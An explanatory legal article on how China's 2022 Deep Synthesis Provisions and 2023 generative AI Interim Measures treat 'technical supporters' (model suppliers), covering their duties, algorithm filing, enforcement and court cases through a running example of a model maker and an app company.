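# Technical supporters (技术支持者) in China's deep synthesis and generative AI rules

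## Who counts as a technical supporter

Under Chinese internet regulation, a technical supporter (技术支持者) is any organisation or individual that provides technical support for a "deep synthesis" service, an online service that uses generative algorithms to make or edit text, images, audio, video or virtual scenes. This legal role comes from the Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis of Internet Information Services (the Deep Synthesis Provisions), which three Chinese government bodies issued jointly on 25 November 2022 and which took effect on 10 January 2023. The Provisions also include two other roles, the service provider and the service user.

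A law on synthetic content needs a role like this because the company that makes a model is often not the one that offers it to the public. Rules that bound only the company with the app would not cover the company that chose the training data and built the voice-cloning function. But if both had the same duties, the model maker would have to check the identities of people it never deals with.

For example, company M has trained a general model that can write text and imitate voices. Company A buys access to the model through an API, which lets A's software call it, and builds a public app on top. Someone types a few lines into the app and hears them read in a familiar voice. The request passes through A to M's model, and the result returns the same way. The person has an account with A and may never have heard of M. Under the Deep Synthesis Provisions, A is the service provider, M is the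 technical supporter and the person is the service user.

### The terms around the role

Deep synthesis covers more than deepfakes. The Provisions list six families of technology, including question answering, text-to-speech, face swapping, image restoration and digital humans, and the list is open-ended. M's model falls under the families for text and for speech. Chinese lawyers debated for a while whether deep synthesis includes algorithms that generate wholly new content or only those that alter or mimic something real. The government's online filing form puts both in a single category, so in practice an ordinary chatbot counts as deep synthesis.

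The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC, 国家互联网信息办公室) is the lead regulator. It coordinates supervision nationally, and its local offices do so in their own areas. The telecoms and public security authorities supervise within their own remits.

Filing (备案) means submitting information on an algorithm to the CAC, which reviews it and issues a filing number. The filer gives details of itself, the algorithm and what it does with the algorithm. For the last part, the filer enters either a product and its functions or a mode of technical service, depending on its role, according to the Guangzhou city government's guide, 广州市工业和信息化局's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*. A company therefore has to decide its role before it can finish the form. The CAC has thirty working days to complete a filing, but 解 and 赵 (2023), two lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, write in *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* that it usually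 takes two to three months.

A service provider must file if its service meets the public-opinion threshold, meaning that it has "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity" (舆论属性或者社会动员能力). The Provisions do not define the phrase, so lawyers borrow from a 2018 rule on security assessments. That rule covers forums, blogs, chat groups, public accounts, short video, livestreaming and mini-programs, plus any other service that gives the public a channel to express opinions or can mobilise people to take a particular action. 解 and 赵 advise reading the phrase broadly, so that a service may qualify if its direct or indirect audience is open and unspecified. The word "indirect" matters for M because its model reaches the public only through A. *China's New AI Regulations* (2023), a client briefing by the American law firm Latham & Watkins, similarly says that the 2018 wording could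 capture almost all internet information services.

### The definitions in Article 23

The three roles stand side by side in Article 23 of the official text, 国家互联网信息办公室's *互联网信息服务深度合成管理规定* (2022).

| Role | Definition in Chinese | In English | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service provider (深度合成服务提供者) | 提供深度合成服务的组织、个人 | An organisation or individual that provides a deep synthesis service | A |
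| Technical supporter (深度合成服务技术支持者) | 为深度合成服务提供技术支持的组织、个人 | An organisation or individual that provides technical support for a deep synthesis service | M |
| Service user (深度合成服务使用者) | 使用深度合成服务制作、复制、发布、传播信息的组织、个人 | An organisation or individual that uses a deep synthesis service to make, copy, publish or spread information | The person with A's app |

The definition of a technical supporter is nearly circular, since it covers anyone who provides technical support for a deep synthesis service. It does not mention models or APIs, and it sets no minimum contribution. It also does not depend on whether anyone pays or how much control the supporter keeps over what the service does. The only firm requirement is a deep synthesis service to support, so the role is defined by a relation to a particular service rather than by a type of company.

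Other articles suggest whom the drafters had in mind. Article 14 gives supporters duties over training data and functions for editing faces and voices, and Article 15 covers "models, templates and other tools" that supporters offer. These provisions fit a model maker much better than a firm that only keeps A's servers running.

Lawyers have read the definition both broadly and narrowly. *CAC Issues Landmark Rule to Rein in Deepfake Misuse*, a note by Zhong Lun, another Chinese law firm, points out that the drafters avoided "technology provider" and "technology supplier". It argues that the wording they chose, taken literally, seems broader and covers enterprises that give only limited technical assistance. Latham & Watkins conclude from the CAC's first list of deep synthesis filings, published in June 2023, that technical supporters are mainly companies that sell generative algorithm services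 to business customers through an API. M is a technical supporter on either reading.

The filing lists are decent evidence of who takes up the role in practice. Supporters made 8 of the 41 filings on that first list. The speech-technology company iFlytek filed a large language model as a technical supporter, while Baidu filed one as a service provider, even though Latham & Watkins name Baidu as an example of a supporter. By August 2024 the lists held 1,919 deep synthesis algorithms, with roughly three filings by service providers for each one by a supporter, according to 王 and 杨 in *AI合规实务文章系列(一)*, an article from the law firm Guantao. That ratio implies about 480 supporter filings. But because the lists include only companies that filed, they cannot establish how far the duty extends, and the literal reading may still be correct.

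English sources translate 技术支持者 in different ways. China Law Translate's version, reproduced in the document archive AGORA as *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022), mostly uses "technical supporter". Zhong Lun uses "technology supporter". The consultancy Asia Growth Partners uses "technical support providers", and both the legal database CYRILLA and DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China* use "providers of technical support for deep synthesis services". The versions with "provider" are the easiest to misread because they are less distinct from "service provider" and can suggest a help desk.

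Some translation errors affect the meaning of the rules. In Article 23, the AGORA copy has "Deep synthesis service providers' technical supporters", which ties the supporter to a company, while the Chinese ties it to a service. In the Chinese text of Article 10, only service providers must review what users enter and what the service produces, but Digital Policy Alert's *Regulations on the Management of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* and Latham & Watkins both extend this duty to technical supporters.

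### From the draft to the final text

The separate role of technical supporter was added after the draft for comment, which had only two roles. The CAC released the draft on 28 January 2022 and published the final version on its website on 11 December, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *China seeks to regulate deep synthesis services and technology* (2023). Creemers (2022), in *Internet Information Service Deep Synthesis Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)*, translates the draft's definition of service providers as organisations "providing deep synthesis services or providing technical support to deep synthesis services". Article 2 of the draft likewise applied the rules both to the use of deep synthesis technology to provide internet information services and to "activities providing technical support" to such services.

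Under the draft, M would have been a service provider with all of A's duties. Read literally, the draft required M to verify users' real identities, review their inputs, run a complaints portal, refute rumours and label the output. M probably could not have done most of this for people whose only account is with A. The draft also required every service provider to file within ten working days of starting service, whether or not the service met the public-opinion threshold.

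The final text took M out of that category. The public-facing duties now fall on A, and M has a shorter list of duties, mainly covering training data, algorithm checks, security assessment of certain tools, filing and cooperation with inspectors. The final text is broader in one respect, because a technical supporter can be an individual, whereas the draft's "service provider" covered only organisations. A lone developer who supplies a voice model to A can therefore qualify.

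The drafters also cut technical support from the scope clause. Article 2 now applies the Provisions only to the use of deep synthesis technology in China to provide internet information services. M provides no such service; it sells model access to a company. A lawyer for M could argue that the Provisions do not cover M, and that the drafters removed wording that once did.

The argument is clever but probably wrong. Articles 14, 15, 19 and 21 all place duties on technical supporters by name, and Article 22 exposes them to penalties. These provisions would have no effect on supporters if the scope clause excluded them. It seems more natural to read Article 2 as defining the activity the rules cover, a deep synthesis service in China, and the later articles as setting out who has which duties in connection with it. The CAC's practice of accepting and publishing supporters' filings also supports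 this reading. A more recent Han Kun overview, *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), describes the scope as covering both service providers and technical supporters and does not mention the gap.

The Provisions give no reason for the cut. Perhaps the drafters were only tidying up when they moved the definitions from Article 2 to Article 23, but that is a guess. It is safest to conclude only that M has the duties that the articles place on technical supporters by name, and that it must obey the prohibitions that bind every organisation and individual, such as the ban in Article 18 on removing labels from synthetic content.

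### Harder cases

If M launches its own app while still selling API access to A, M is a service provider for its own app and a technical supporter for A's. Article 23 is fairly clear on this, because each role attaches to a service and nothing in the article makes the roles exclusive. According to Zhong Lun's filing guide, *Deciphering the AIGC Compliance Blueprint (Part II)*, a company with both roles for one algorithm files separately in each capacity. A must also file as a service provider, regardless of what M has already filed. If M and A are subsidiaries of one group and share the algorithm, the group can choose the subsidiary that controls the algorithm to do the filing.

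Cloud hosts are harder to classify. Suppose company C rents M the servers on which the model runs but has no part in the model itself. C provides technical support in the ordinary sense, and A's app would stop without it. Zhong Lun's literal reading, which includes even limited assistance, would seem to cover C, though the firm does not discuss hosting. But C has no training data to manage, no generative algorithm to review and nothing obvious to enter on a form about how the algorithm works. The better reading is probably that hosting alone does not make C a technical supporter, but the wording does not exclude it. The answer changes if C also offers its customers a choice of models through an API, because C is then doing what M does.

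It is unclear whether a developer that releases open weights (the numerical parameters of a trained model, free for anyone to download) provides technical support "for" the services that use them. Suppose A downloads M's model and runs it on its own machines. M has arguably provided technical support for A's service, since Article 23 requires neither payment nor a contract. But one could equally argue that M only published a file, and that supporting a service means doing something for that service in particular. Article 8 fits the second view somewhat better, because it requires the service provider to remind its technical supporters of their security obligations, which assumes that the two are in contact. *Legal Landscapes*, a 2026 survey by Wang, Zhu and colleagues, partners at the Chinese firm Shihui, treats a company's choice between its own model, an open-source one and an API as shaping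 its legal role. However, its advice is for the company that adopts the model and does not settle the position of the developer that released it. If M also helps A adapt the model to its app, there is little doubt that M is a technical supporter.

The definition as written covers a foreign M. Article 23 has no test of nationality or place of business, and Article 2's territorial condition concerns where the technology is used to provide a service, which here is China. Latham & Watkins therefore warn that the rules may capture foreign entities, and give OpenAI as an example of a technical supporter. Enforcement has so far been more visible against companies like A. 解 and 赵 report that on 31 July 2023 a leading app store operator announced the removal of nearly 100 apps that offered ChatGPT-related services and told the developers to make sure they complied with the Deep Synthesis Provisions.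 王 and 杨, who date the removals to August, identify the store as Apple's. The companies that lost their listings had, like A, built apps for the Chinese public on a foreign model.

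## What the Deep Synthesis Provisions require of a technical supporter

The table sets M's duties under the Deep Synthesis Provisions beside A's, following the official Chinese text.

| Article | Duty | A (service provider) | M (technical supporter) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Run internal systems for user registration, ethics review, data security, fraud prevention and emergencies | Yes | No |
| 8 | Publish platform rules; remind supporters and users of their security obligations | Yes | No |
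| 9 | Check users' real identities | Yes | No |
| 10 | Review what users enter and what the service produces; act on illegal and harmful content | Yes | No |
| 11 | Rebut rumours and report them | Yes | No |
| 12 | Run a channel for appeals and complaints | Yes | No |
| 14 | Keep training data secure and follow the rules on personal information | Yes | Yes |
| 14 | Prompt users to inform the person whose face or voice they edit and to get separate consent | Yes | Yes |
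| 15 | Review the algorithm regularly | Yes | Yes |
| 15 | Assess the security of tools for biometric information or sensitive objects and scenes | Yes | Yes |
| 16, 17 | Label synthetic content and keep logs | Yes | No |
| 19 | File the algorithm and show the filing number | Yes, above the public-opinion threshold | Yes, but lawyers disagree about the threshold |
| 20 | Assess the security of new products above the threshold | Yes | No |
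| 21 | Cooperate with inspections and suspend services when ordered | Yes | Yes |

Suppose someone uses A's app to make a recording in which a mayor seems to announce that the tap water is unsafe. A must check the person's identity beforehand, screen the request and the result, label the audio and keep the logs. If A finds that the recording is spreading as news, it must rebut the false claim and report to the CAC. M has none of these duties, even though its model handled both the request and the recording.

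Under Articles 16 and 17 of the Provisions, only service providers have to label content and keep logs. Latham & Watkins describes these as duties of supporters too, perhaps because it treats the Provisions together with the 2023 generative AI rules.

### Training data and consent

Article 14 requires M to manage its training data more strictly, take unspecified "necessary measures" to secure it, and follow the rules on personal information if the data contains any. The duty may be narrower than it seems, because Article 23 defines training data as annotated or benchmark datasets used to train machine-learning models. Developers train language models mostly on unannotated text, so a literal reading could exclude much of M's data. M would be unwise to rely on that reading, because a recording of an identifiable person is personal information whether or not it is annotated, and the Personal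 Information Protection Law applies to it directly.

The second half of Article 14 covers functions that edit faces, voices and other biometric information. A and M must each prompt the user to inform the person whose face or voice the user edits, and to obtain that person's separate consent, meaning consent to this particular use rather than to a bundle of terms. Latham & Watkins instead describe service providers and supporters as having to notify the person and obtain the consent themselves, which would be close to impossible for M.

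Imitating a voice may not count as editing one. Article 14 mentions only "editing" functions, while Article 15 covers tools that "generate or edit" biometric information, and Article 17 lists voice imitation as a kind of speech generation. M's lawyer could therefore argue that imitation is generation and needs no prompt. But the rule seems meant to protect the person whose voice is used, and a cloned voice can harm that person at least as much as an altered recording. The safer view is that M needs the prompt whenever its model imitates an identifiable person, but not for an invented voice.

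M still has to prompt users it has no direct contact with, and the Provisions do not explain how. In practice, M would have to do this through A. M can require A by contract to show the prompt, or it can build its API to refuse voice-cloning requests unless A's software confirms that the user has seen the prompt. Since A has the same duty, one prompt in A's app could satisfy both companies' duties.

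The 2026 Han Kun overview by 解 and colleagues advises companies to build a pop-up for separate consent into the editing process. That works well when users clone their own voices, but if they clone someone else's, only the user sees the pop-up, and neither A nor M can easily tell whether the other person agreed. It is unclear whether M breaches Article 14 if A promises to show the prompt and later removes it. An API that checks for confirmation would probably protect M better than a contract clause alone.

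### Algorithm reviews and security assessments

Article 15 requires both companies to review, evaluate and verify their generative algorithms regularly, but it sets no interval. It also requires a security assessment for models, templates and other tools that can generate or edit biometric information. M's model imitates voices, so M needs one. Tools for "special objects or scenes" that may affect national security, the national image, national interests or the public interest also need an assessment. This wording is loose enough that a general model without a voice function might need one too.

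M can carry out the assessment itself or hire a professional body. This duty does not depend on the public-opinion threshold. The assessment in Article 20 does, and it applies only to A, when A launches a new product, application or function above the threshold.

What M should assess is less clear. Latham & Watkins treat Article 15 as one of the triggers for the 2018 rule on security assessments, whose checklist includes identity checks on users, log retention and a complaints system. That list suits A much better than M. Article 15 itself requires only an assessment "in accordance with law" and does not mention the 2018 rule. 解 and 赵 noted in 2023 that regulators had not yet issued detailed guidance on assessing generative AI products, though assessments were already demanding in practice.

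### The dispute over Article 19

The first paragraph of Article 19 requires service providers above the public-opinion threshold to file under the earlier Algorithm Recommendation Provisions of 2022. The second paragraph requires technical supporters to file "by reference to the preceding paragraph" (参照前款规定) but does not repeat the threshold. Lawyers can read this omission in two ways.

On one reading, "by reference" applies the whole first paragraph, including the threshold. 解 and colleagues appear to read it this way in their 2026 overview, where they write that service providers and technical supporters above the threshold must both file. (Grammatically, the threshold in the Chinese phrase could apply to service providers alone, but that reading is less natural.) Latham & Watkins also write that the duty to file arises only above the threshold.

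The other reading is that the reference brings in only the procedure. The threshold determines which service providers must file, while the second paragraph covers technical supporters and sets no such limit. *Published Seventh CAC Domestic Deep Synthesis Service Algorithm Filing List*, Digital Policy Alert's notice about the August 2024 list, applies the threshold to service providers and then adds that technical supporters must comply with the procedures. But the notice is a summary and contains no argument for this reading, so it is weak support.

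The readings give the same result for M as long as it supplies A, whose app is open to everyone. They differ if M's only customer is company B, which runs an online dubbing service for a dozen film studios. B is probably below the threshold, in which case it need not file. M need not file either on the first reading, but on the second it must, even though B is the company running the service. This odd result counts in favour of the first reading. A defender of the second could reply that M may sign up a customer like A at any time, so the CAC has reason to want M on record early.

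The CAC's practice does not settle the matter. Latham & Watkins note that internet companies normally file voluntarily, although regulators can ask them to. Pi, Li and Singh (2026) compare the Chinese and British registers in *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis*. They report that filing in practice covers all public-facing AI services, including APIs that users can access. When summarizing Article 19, they mention only service providers above the threshold, yet a fifth of the entries they counted came from supporters.

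The first reading is probably right, but M would gain little from relying on it, because M would have to track what every customer does with the model.

### What a supporter files

Under the Algorithm Recommendation Provisions, a company must file within ten working days of starting its service, report changes within ten working days, and cancel the filing within twenty working days of stopping. M's time to file presumably starts when it begins supplying a customer. Once M has a filing number, it must display the number prominently on its website or other outlet, with a link to the published information.

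M begins with information about itself and can move on to the algorithm only after completing that step. Pi and colleagues list what it needs:

- a business licence
- identification for its legal representative
- identification and proof of employment for the person responsible for the algorithm
- a letter of commitment
- the record or licence that websites and apps need to operate in mainland China

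This list suits an established Chinese company, but a lone developer may have no business licence to submit. Some foreign groups can evidently meet the requirements. Feng's South China Morning Post article *China approves 487 deepfake algorithms* reports that the American computer maker HP was in the August 2024 batch.

The most substantial document is the algorithm security self-assessment report, for which the CAC has separate service provider and technical supporter templates. According to Pi and colleagues' comparison, both templates require material on risk mitigation, the protection of users' rights, model security and data security. Only the service provider's template also requires "content ecosystem governance", which broadly means controlling illegal and harmful material and encouraging approved content. This matches the Provisions, under which the service provider, not the supporter,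 reviews content. It is less clear what a supporter whose direct customers are companies should write about users' rights.

Pi and colleagues call the Chinese system "pre-market approval", although the ten-day rule on its face lets a service start before it files. App stores largely prevent A from doing this, because Article 13 requires them to check an app's filing and security assessment. M does not distribute its API through an app store, so pressure to file is more likely to come from its customers. 解 and 赵 predicted in 2023 that clients in heavily regulated industries such as finance, telecoms and healthcare would come to require their suppliers to file.

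Filing can also bring benefits. Pi and colleagues report that Shenzhen offers subsidies of up to 1 million yuan for each registered algorithm. According to 解 and colleagues, ethics rules that took effect in March 2026 let a company skip a second review by outside experts if its completed filing included an ethics review.

### The register

Pi and colleagues counted 5,822 entries from 3,787 entities in the register as of November 2025. Generative AI service providers accounted for 67.3% of the entries and technical supporters for 20.0%, or about 1,160. The rest were other algorithms, such as those for recommendation and search.

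Supporters had 8 entries in June 2023 and, by the estimate given earlier, about 480 in August 2024. That number more than doubled over the next fifteen months. Their share of generative entries has stayed between about a fifth and a quarter, so the role has grown roughly in line with the industry.

These figures count algorithms rather than companies. About three quarters of the entities had one entry, while Tencent had 33 and ByteDance 23. iFlytek's 2023 filing is still the clearest named example of a filing by a supporter.

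On 9 November 2026 the CAC opened a unified filing system for generative AI, algorithms, deep synthesis and blockchain services, and closed the old algorithm filing system the same day, according to its notice. The public can search the new system by entity name, filing name or filing number, according to the technology news site IT Home. A can now look M up before signing a contract. Previously the CAC released filings in batches as Word documents, which Pi and colleagues had to compile by hand.

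But A may not learn much about M's model from the search. Under the old system, the CAC published only basic facts such as the algorithm's name, category and main purpose, and withheld the technical details. Generative AI services are also still filed separately, alongside the shared system. 国家网信办's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) puts the number of filed services at 1,245 as of 31 October 2026.

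### Inspections, penalties and enforcement

Under Article 21, M must cooperate with inspections and provide the technical help and data that inspectors need. If the authorities find that a deep synthesis service carries a large information security risk, they can also order A or M to suspend information updates, account registration or other services and fix the problem. For M, such an order would probably mean disabling voice imitation or cutting off A's access to the model. An order to M could have a much wider effect than an order to A, because if M had to disable voice imitation for everyone, its other customers would lose it too.

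The 2022 draft set its own fines, from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, but the final text sets none. Article 22 instead refers to the penalties in "relevant laws and administrative regulations", with heavier ones for serious consequences, and also allows for public security penalties and criminal prosecution. It does not name these laws and regulations, but Article 1 lists those the Provisions are based on: the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law, the Personal Information Protection Law and the Measures for the Administration of Internet Information Services.

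The penalty M could face therefore depends on what it did wrong. If it trained its model on people's voices unlawfully, the Personal Information Protection Law would apply. In serious cases, Article 66 allows fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover, far more than the draft's maximum.

A penalty for failing to file is harder to identify. Article 22 refers only to laws and administrative regulations, and the filing duty comes from departmental rules, which rank below both. M could argue that no law or administrative regulation punishes a supporter for failing to file an algorithm. Relying on that argument would be risky, however. Pi and colleagues list blocked launches, forced takedowns, fines and, in extreme cases, criminal liability among the consequences for companies that do not complete a filing.

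Enforcement became more visible in 2026. In April the CAC had local offices act against the video editor CapCut, the Cat Box app and the Instant Dream AI website for failing to label synthetic content properly, according to GMT8 Press' *The Cyberspace Administration has lawfully dealt with websites and platforms* (2026). The measures included warnings and correction orders, based partly on the Cybersecurity Law. These cases are weak evidence about the risk to M, because labelling is a service provider's duty under the Provisions.

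The CAC also began a national campaign against abuses in AI applications that month, with missing filings and registrations among its first targets. *企业AI备案了吗？* (朱 and 吕, 2026), an article from the law firm Jincheng Tongda, reports that the first phase dealt with more than 14,000 websites, apps, agents and other AI products. The law firm Merits & Tree dates the announcement of these results to 6 July. The Jincheng Tongda article's main example is a company in A's position, which called another firm's filed model through an API and assumed that it had nothing to file itself. The local regulator disagreed and made the company fix the problem.

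None of these accounts identifies a company punished for breaching its duties as a technical supporter. The total of 14,000 products does not separate the roles, so some may have come from supporters. Cases against supporters may be rarer because an inspector can test A's labels by downloading the app, but needs M's cooperation to check M's training data or algorithm reviews.

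## How the 2023 generative AI rules treat model suppliers

The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services (the Interim Measures) do not use the term "technical supporter", although summaries that combine them with the Deep Synthesis Provisions often suggest that they do. They set out only two roles, the service provider and the service user. Seven government bodies, led by the CAC, issued the Interim Measures on 10 July 2023, and they took effect on 15 August, seven months after the Provisions did.

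Article 22 of 国家互联网信息办公室's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023) defines a service provider as an organisation or individual that uses generative AI technology to provide generative AI services, including through an API. M supplies its model through an API, so although it is a technical supporter under the 2022 rules, it looks like a service provider under the 2023 ones. A is also a service provider, because it runs the public app. A may also be M's service user, since the definition of a user includes organisations.

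The April 2023 draft covered model suppliers more clearly than the final text does. Han Kun's *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》与征求意见稿对比* (2023) compares the two versions. Article 5 of the draft covered those who "support others" in generating text, images or sound through an API, and made them responsible as producers of the output. M's business fits that description. The final text drops the words about supporting others and refers instead to providing a generative AI service through an API, a small change that affects whether M is covered at all.

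### What the role would require of M

If M is a service provider, it has the same duties as A, although the two companies can do quite different things about them.

| Article | Duty of a service provider | What M can do | What A can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Prevent discrimination in algorithm design, choice of training data, model building and the service | Most of it, but not in A's app | Act only within its own app |
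| 7 | Use lawfully sourced data and foundation models, respect intellectual property and personal information, and improve data quality | All of it | Check where M's model comes from, but not M's data |
| 9 | Take responsibility as a producer of online content; sign agreements with registered users | Control the model, but not what people ask of it; sign with A | All of it, within the limits of M's model |
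| 14 | Stop and remove illegal output, correct the model, report to the authorities and act against offending users | Retrain the model or cut off A | Block outputs and users, but not retrain |
| 15 | Run a complaints channel | Hear from A, but rarely from the public | All of it |
| 19 | Explain training data and algorithms to inspectors | All of it | Very little without M |

Article 7 covers the processing of data for "pre-training" and "optimisation training", without the Deep Synthesis Provisions' limit to annotated or benchmark datasets. It also requires lawfully sourced foundation models, the large general models on which others build. This requirement matters more to A, which must be able to show that M's model is legitimate.

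Article 9 is a bigger change for M. Under the Deep Synthesis Provisions, M does not have to review the fake recording of the mayor. As a service provider under the Interim Measures, M would have a content producer's responsibility for it, even though a stranger ordered it through someone else's app. Under Article 14, once M discovered the recording, it would also have to stop the model from producing it, correct the model through further training or similar measures, and report the matter. The draft gave service providers three months to prevent a repeat by retraining, but the final text sets no deadline.

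The 2023 rules do not make clear whether M must label output. Article 12 requires service providers to label images, video and other output in accordance with the Deep Synthesis Provisions, which place that duty on A and not on M. M could argue that the cross-reference also covers who must label. A regulator could answer that it covers only the method of labelling, and that who must label depends on Article 12 itself. The sensible arrangement is for A to label the output and for M to require this by contract, but the contract might not protect M if A failed to do it.

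The penalties are also clearer than under the Provisions. Where no law or administrative regulation sets a penalty, Article 21 lets the authorities warn the company, criticize it publicly and order it to make corrections. They can suspend the service if the company refuses to make them or the case is serious. M therefore could not argue, as a technical supporter could, that no higher-ranking law punishes its failure to file.

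### Is M covered if it sells only to businesses?

Article 2 limits the Interim Measures to services that generate content for "the public" in China. It expressly excludes companies and research bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering such services to the public. *平衡与发展* (段, 蔡 and 金, 2023), another Han Kun commentary, welcomes the exclusion as a relief for model developers at the research stage and for companies that use generative AI internally.

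If M's only customer is a bank whose staff use the model to summarise contracts, both M and the bank should fall outside the rules, because neither offers a generative AI service to the public. The case is harder when a business, A, passes M's output on to the public.

M has a decent argument that the rules still don't cover it. Article 2 defines "generative AI services" as services to the public in China, and Article 22 uses that term in its API clause. On a narrow reading, an API is one way of serving the public, and supplying an API does not make a company's customers "the public". M might then be covered if it let anyone sign up for access, but not if it negotiated a contract with A. The final rules also dropped the draft's words about supporting others, which helps this argument because those words described a supplier with no public service of its own.

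On the broad reading, the rules cover M because its output reaches the public, whether or not M deals with the public directly. Article 2 does not require a direct relationship. The drafters also kept the API clause, which would have little effect if it excluded most companies that sell model access. And if the rules did not cover M, the duties to correct the model and explain its training data would fall on A, which lacks the means to perform them.

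段 and colleagues do not address a supplier in exactly M's position, but their account of another deletion points towards the broad reading. The draft required service providers to verify users' real identities. The lawyers suggest that the drafters may have removed this requirement partly because companies supplying generative AI through APIs often do not need to verify identities and would struggle to do so. This explanation is a guess about the drafters' reasons, but it makes sense only if API suppliers are service providers.

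The narrow reading seems slightly better on the wording alone. But the broad reading fits the purpose of the rules and the CAC's later filing practice, so M should probably plan on being covered as long as it supplies A.

If the model supplier is abroad, the rules mostly put pressure on the domestic company that uses its model. Under Article 20, the CAC notifies the relevant bodies to act against non-compliant services from outside China. 段 and colleagues expect measures such as blocking access. They add that a domestic company that embeds a foreign service in its own public product must comply with the rules, and risks penalties under Article 21 if it does not.

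### Supporter under one rule, service provider under the other

The Deep Synthesis Provisions remain in force, and the Interim Measures refer to them for labelling without replacing their definitions. M can therefore be both a technical supporter when the CAC examines its algorithm filing and a service provider when the CAC examines its generative AI service.

M therefore cannot avoid a duty under the Interim Measures by showing that the Provisions impose that duty only on A. Filing as a technical supporter also does not prove that M is outside the Interim Measures, because coverage depends on whether M itself provides a generative AI service to the public.

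### Pi's criticism and the filing system

*Missing Value Chain in Generative AI Governance China as an example* (Pi, 2024) contains the best-developed criticism of the single role. Pi argues that the Deep Synthesis Provisions allowed for one company building a model and another turning it into a product, but that the Interim Measures dropped this distinction. Pi gives the example of a company that adds ChatGPT to its public app through OpenAI's API. Article 4 of the Measures requires the company to prevent discrimination in algorithm design and the choice of training data, but it can see neither. Pi also worries that strict duties could fall on small firms that adapt models, while the large firms that own the models escape the main burden.

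The criticism is weaker for Article 4 than it first appears, because that article applies to using generative AI services as well as providing them. On Pi's reading, an ordinary person who uses A's app would also be answerable for the training data, which is absurd. It makes more sense to read Article 4 as requiring each party to prevent discrimination in the work it does. Article 7 similarly regulates the training a company carries out, so a company that does no training has little to do beyond choosing a lawful model.

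Pi's argument is stronger for Articles 14 and 19. A cannot retrain M's model after an illegal output or explain M's training data to an inspector. A can promise to pass such requests to M, but nothing in the Interim Measures requires M to help.

Practice has since moved some way towards Pi's position. The CAC now runs a filing procedure for generative AI services, but applications that directly call a filed model's capabilities, through an API or otherwise, only have to register with a local CAC office. If M has filed, A can rely on that filing and register. The CAC counted 955 registered applications or functions as of 31 October 2026, alongside the 1,245 filed services. It added 133 filings and 224 registrations in September and October, so most new entries now come from companies in A's position.

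The CAC's notice also requires A to tell the public whose model it uses. A's live application must display the model's name and its filing or registration number, either prominently or on the product's details page. This makes M visible in the regulatory system, which the text of the Interim Measures does not do. It also helps companies tell whether a foundation model has a lawful source, a problem Pi raised in 2024. Pi suggested that an official filing might serve as evidence. Even then, Pi was unsure about the status of foreign models that developers can download and adapt, such as Meta's LLaMA.

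But this restores the distinction only in procedure. Article 17 mentions security assessments and algorithm filing but no lighter route for applications, and registration does not change A's duties under Articles 14 and 19. The totals also don't cleanly separate model suppliers from app companies, because a filed service may be a model that M sells to others, a chatbot that its maker runs itself, or both. The registration route is for applications that call a filed model "directly", so A may no longer qualify if it retrains M's model on its own recordings.

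The system also puts commercial pressure on model suppliers to file. Companies with public apps need a filed model to register, so a supplier that relied on the narrow reading of Article 2 and did not file would struggle to sell to them.

### How courts divide responsibility

Being a service provider under the Interim Measures does not by itself make M or A liable to someone they have harmed. The Interim Measures are a departmental rule. The lawyer 曾琳 explains in 检察日报's *破解AI治理难题，立法该如何发力？* (2026) that courts can use them when reasoning about a company's duty of care, but not as the direct legal basis for finding copyright infringement.

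The early landmark case concerned Ultraman, a Japanese superhero. The plaintiff held exclusive rights to the character in China, and the defendant ran a website that would draw it on request. According to Bird & Bird's *Liability of AI Service Providers for Copyright Infringement*, the site used an unnamed third party's image generator through an API. In its judgment of 8 February, Guangzhou Internet Court (2024) held the site's operator liable for copyright infringement even though the model belonged to the third party.

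*The world's first case involving a generative artificial intelligence* (Jiang and Wu, 2024) identifies three duties of care that the court set for service providers: to run a complaints system, to warn users of risks and to label output prominently. A provider can do all three without access to the model, so in this respect the court avoided the problem that Pi describes. But the model's supplier was not a defendant, so the court did not decide whether the supplier would also have been liable.

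A case about a cloned voice is much closer to that of M and A. The Beijing Internet Court's *涉人工智能典型案例* (2025), a collection of model cases, describes a voice actor who found an AI version of their voice in recordings circulating on popular apps. A media company had commissioned recordings from the actor and passed the audio to a software company, which built a text-to-speech product from a single recording and sold it on a cloud platform. Another company then used the product, unaltered, on its own platform through an API.

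The court ordered the media company and the software company to pay damages because they had used the voice without the actor's consent. The media company's copyright in the recordings did not give it the right to license an AI version of the voice. The software company also had to apologise, as did the company that called the product through the API, but the latter owed no damages because it was not at fault. The cloud platform and a reseller were not at fault either. In the running example, M would have to pay damages, while A would only have to apologise. This is good evidence that a Chinese court will hold a supplier liable even when another company runs the app, at least where the supplier made the unlawful product.

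In another case from the same collection, the company behind an app made face-swapping templates from a video blogger's clips and offered them to paying users. It argued that it had not itself processed the blogger's personal information because a third party supplied the face-swapping technology. The court disagreed and ordered it to apologize and pay compensation. The two results are compatible because this company had itself collected the clips and turned them into templates, whereas the company in the voice case had bought a finished product and had no apparent part in misusing the recording.

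Calling a service "technical" also offers limited protection. In another of the court's cases, an app let users build AI companions modelled on a celebrity. The court found that the operator was no longer a neutral provider of technical services, because it had used its rules and algorithms to organise and encourage users to create the infringing material. A court might apply the same reasoning to a supplier that designed a voice model to imitate celebrities, even if the supplier never dealt with the public.

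Liang reports that in January 2026 the Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed a claim over a chatbot that gave the wrong address for a university campus and then promised 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. The court required fault, so a bad output alone was not enough for liability. The defendant had both developed and operated the service, so the case does not help to divide responsibility between M and A.

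On 7 September 2026, the Supreme People's Court issued general guidance in Opinions that refer to AI developers, providers and users, and so separate the maker of a model from the company that offers it. Under the Opinions, liability requires fault unless a statute provides otherwise. *规则转译*, a commentary by the legal scholar 孙昊亮 (2026), lists factors that set each party's duty of care, including the system's autonomy, transparency and risks, and whether preventing the harm was technically possible.

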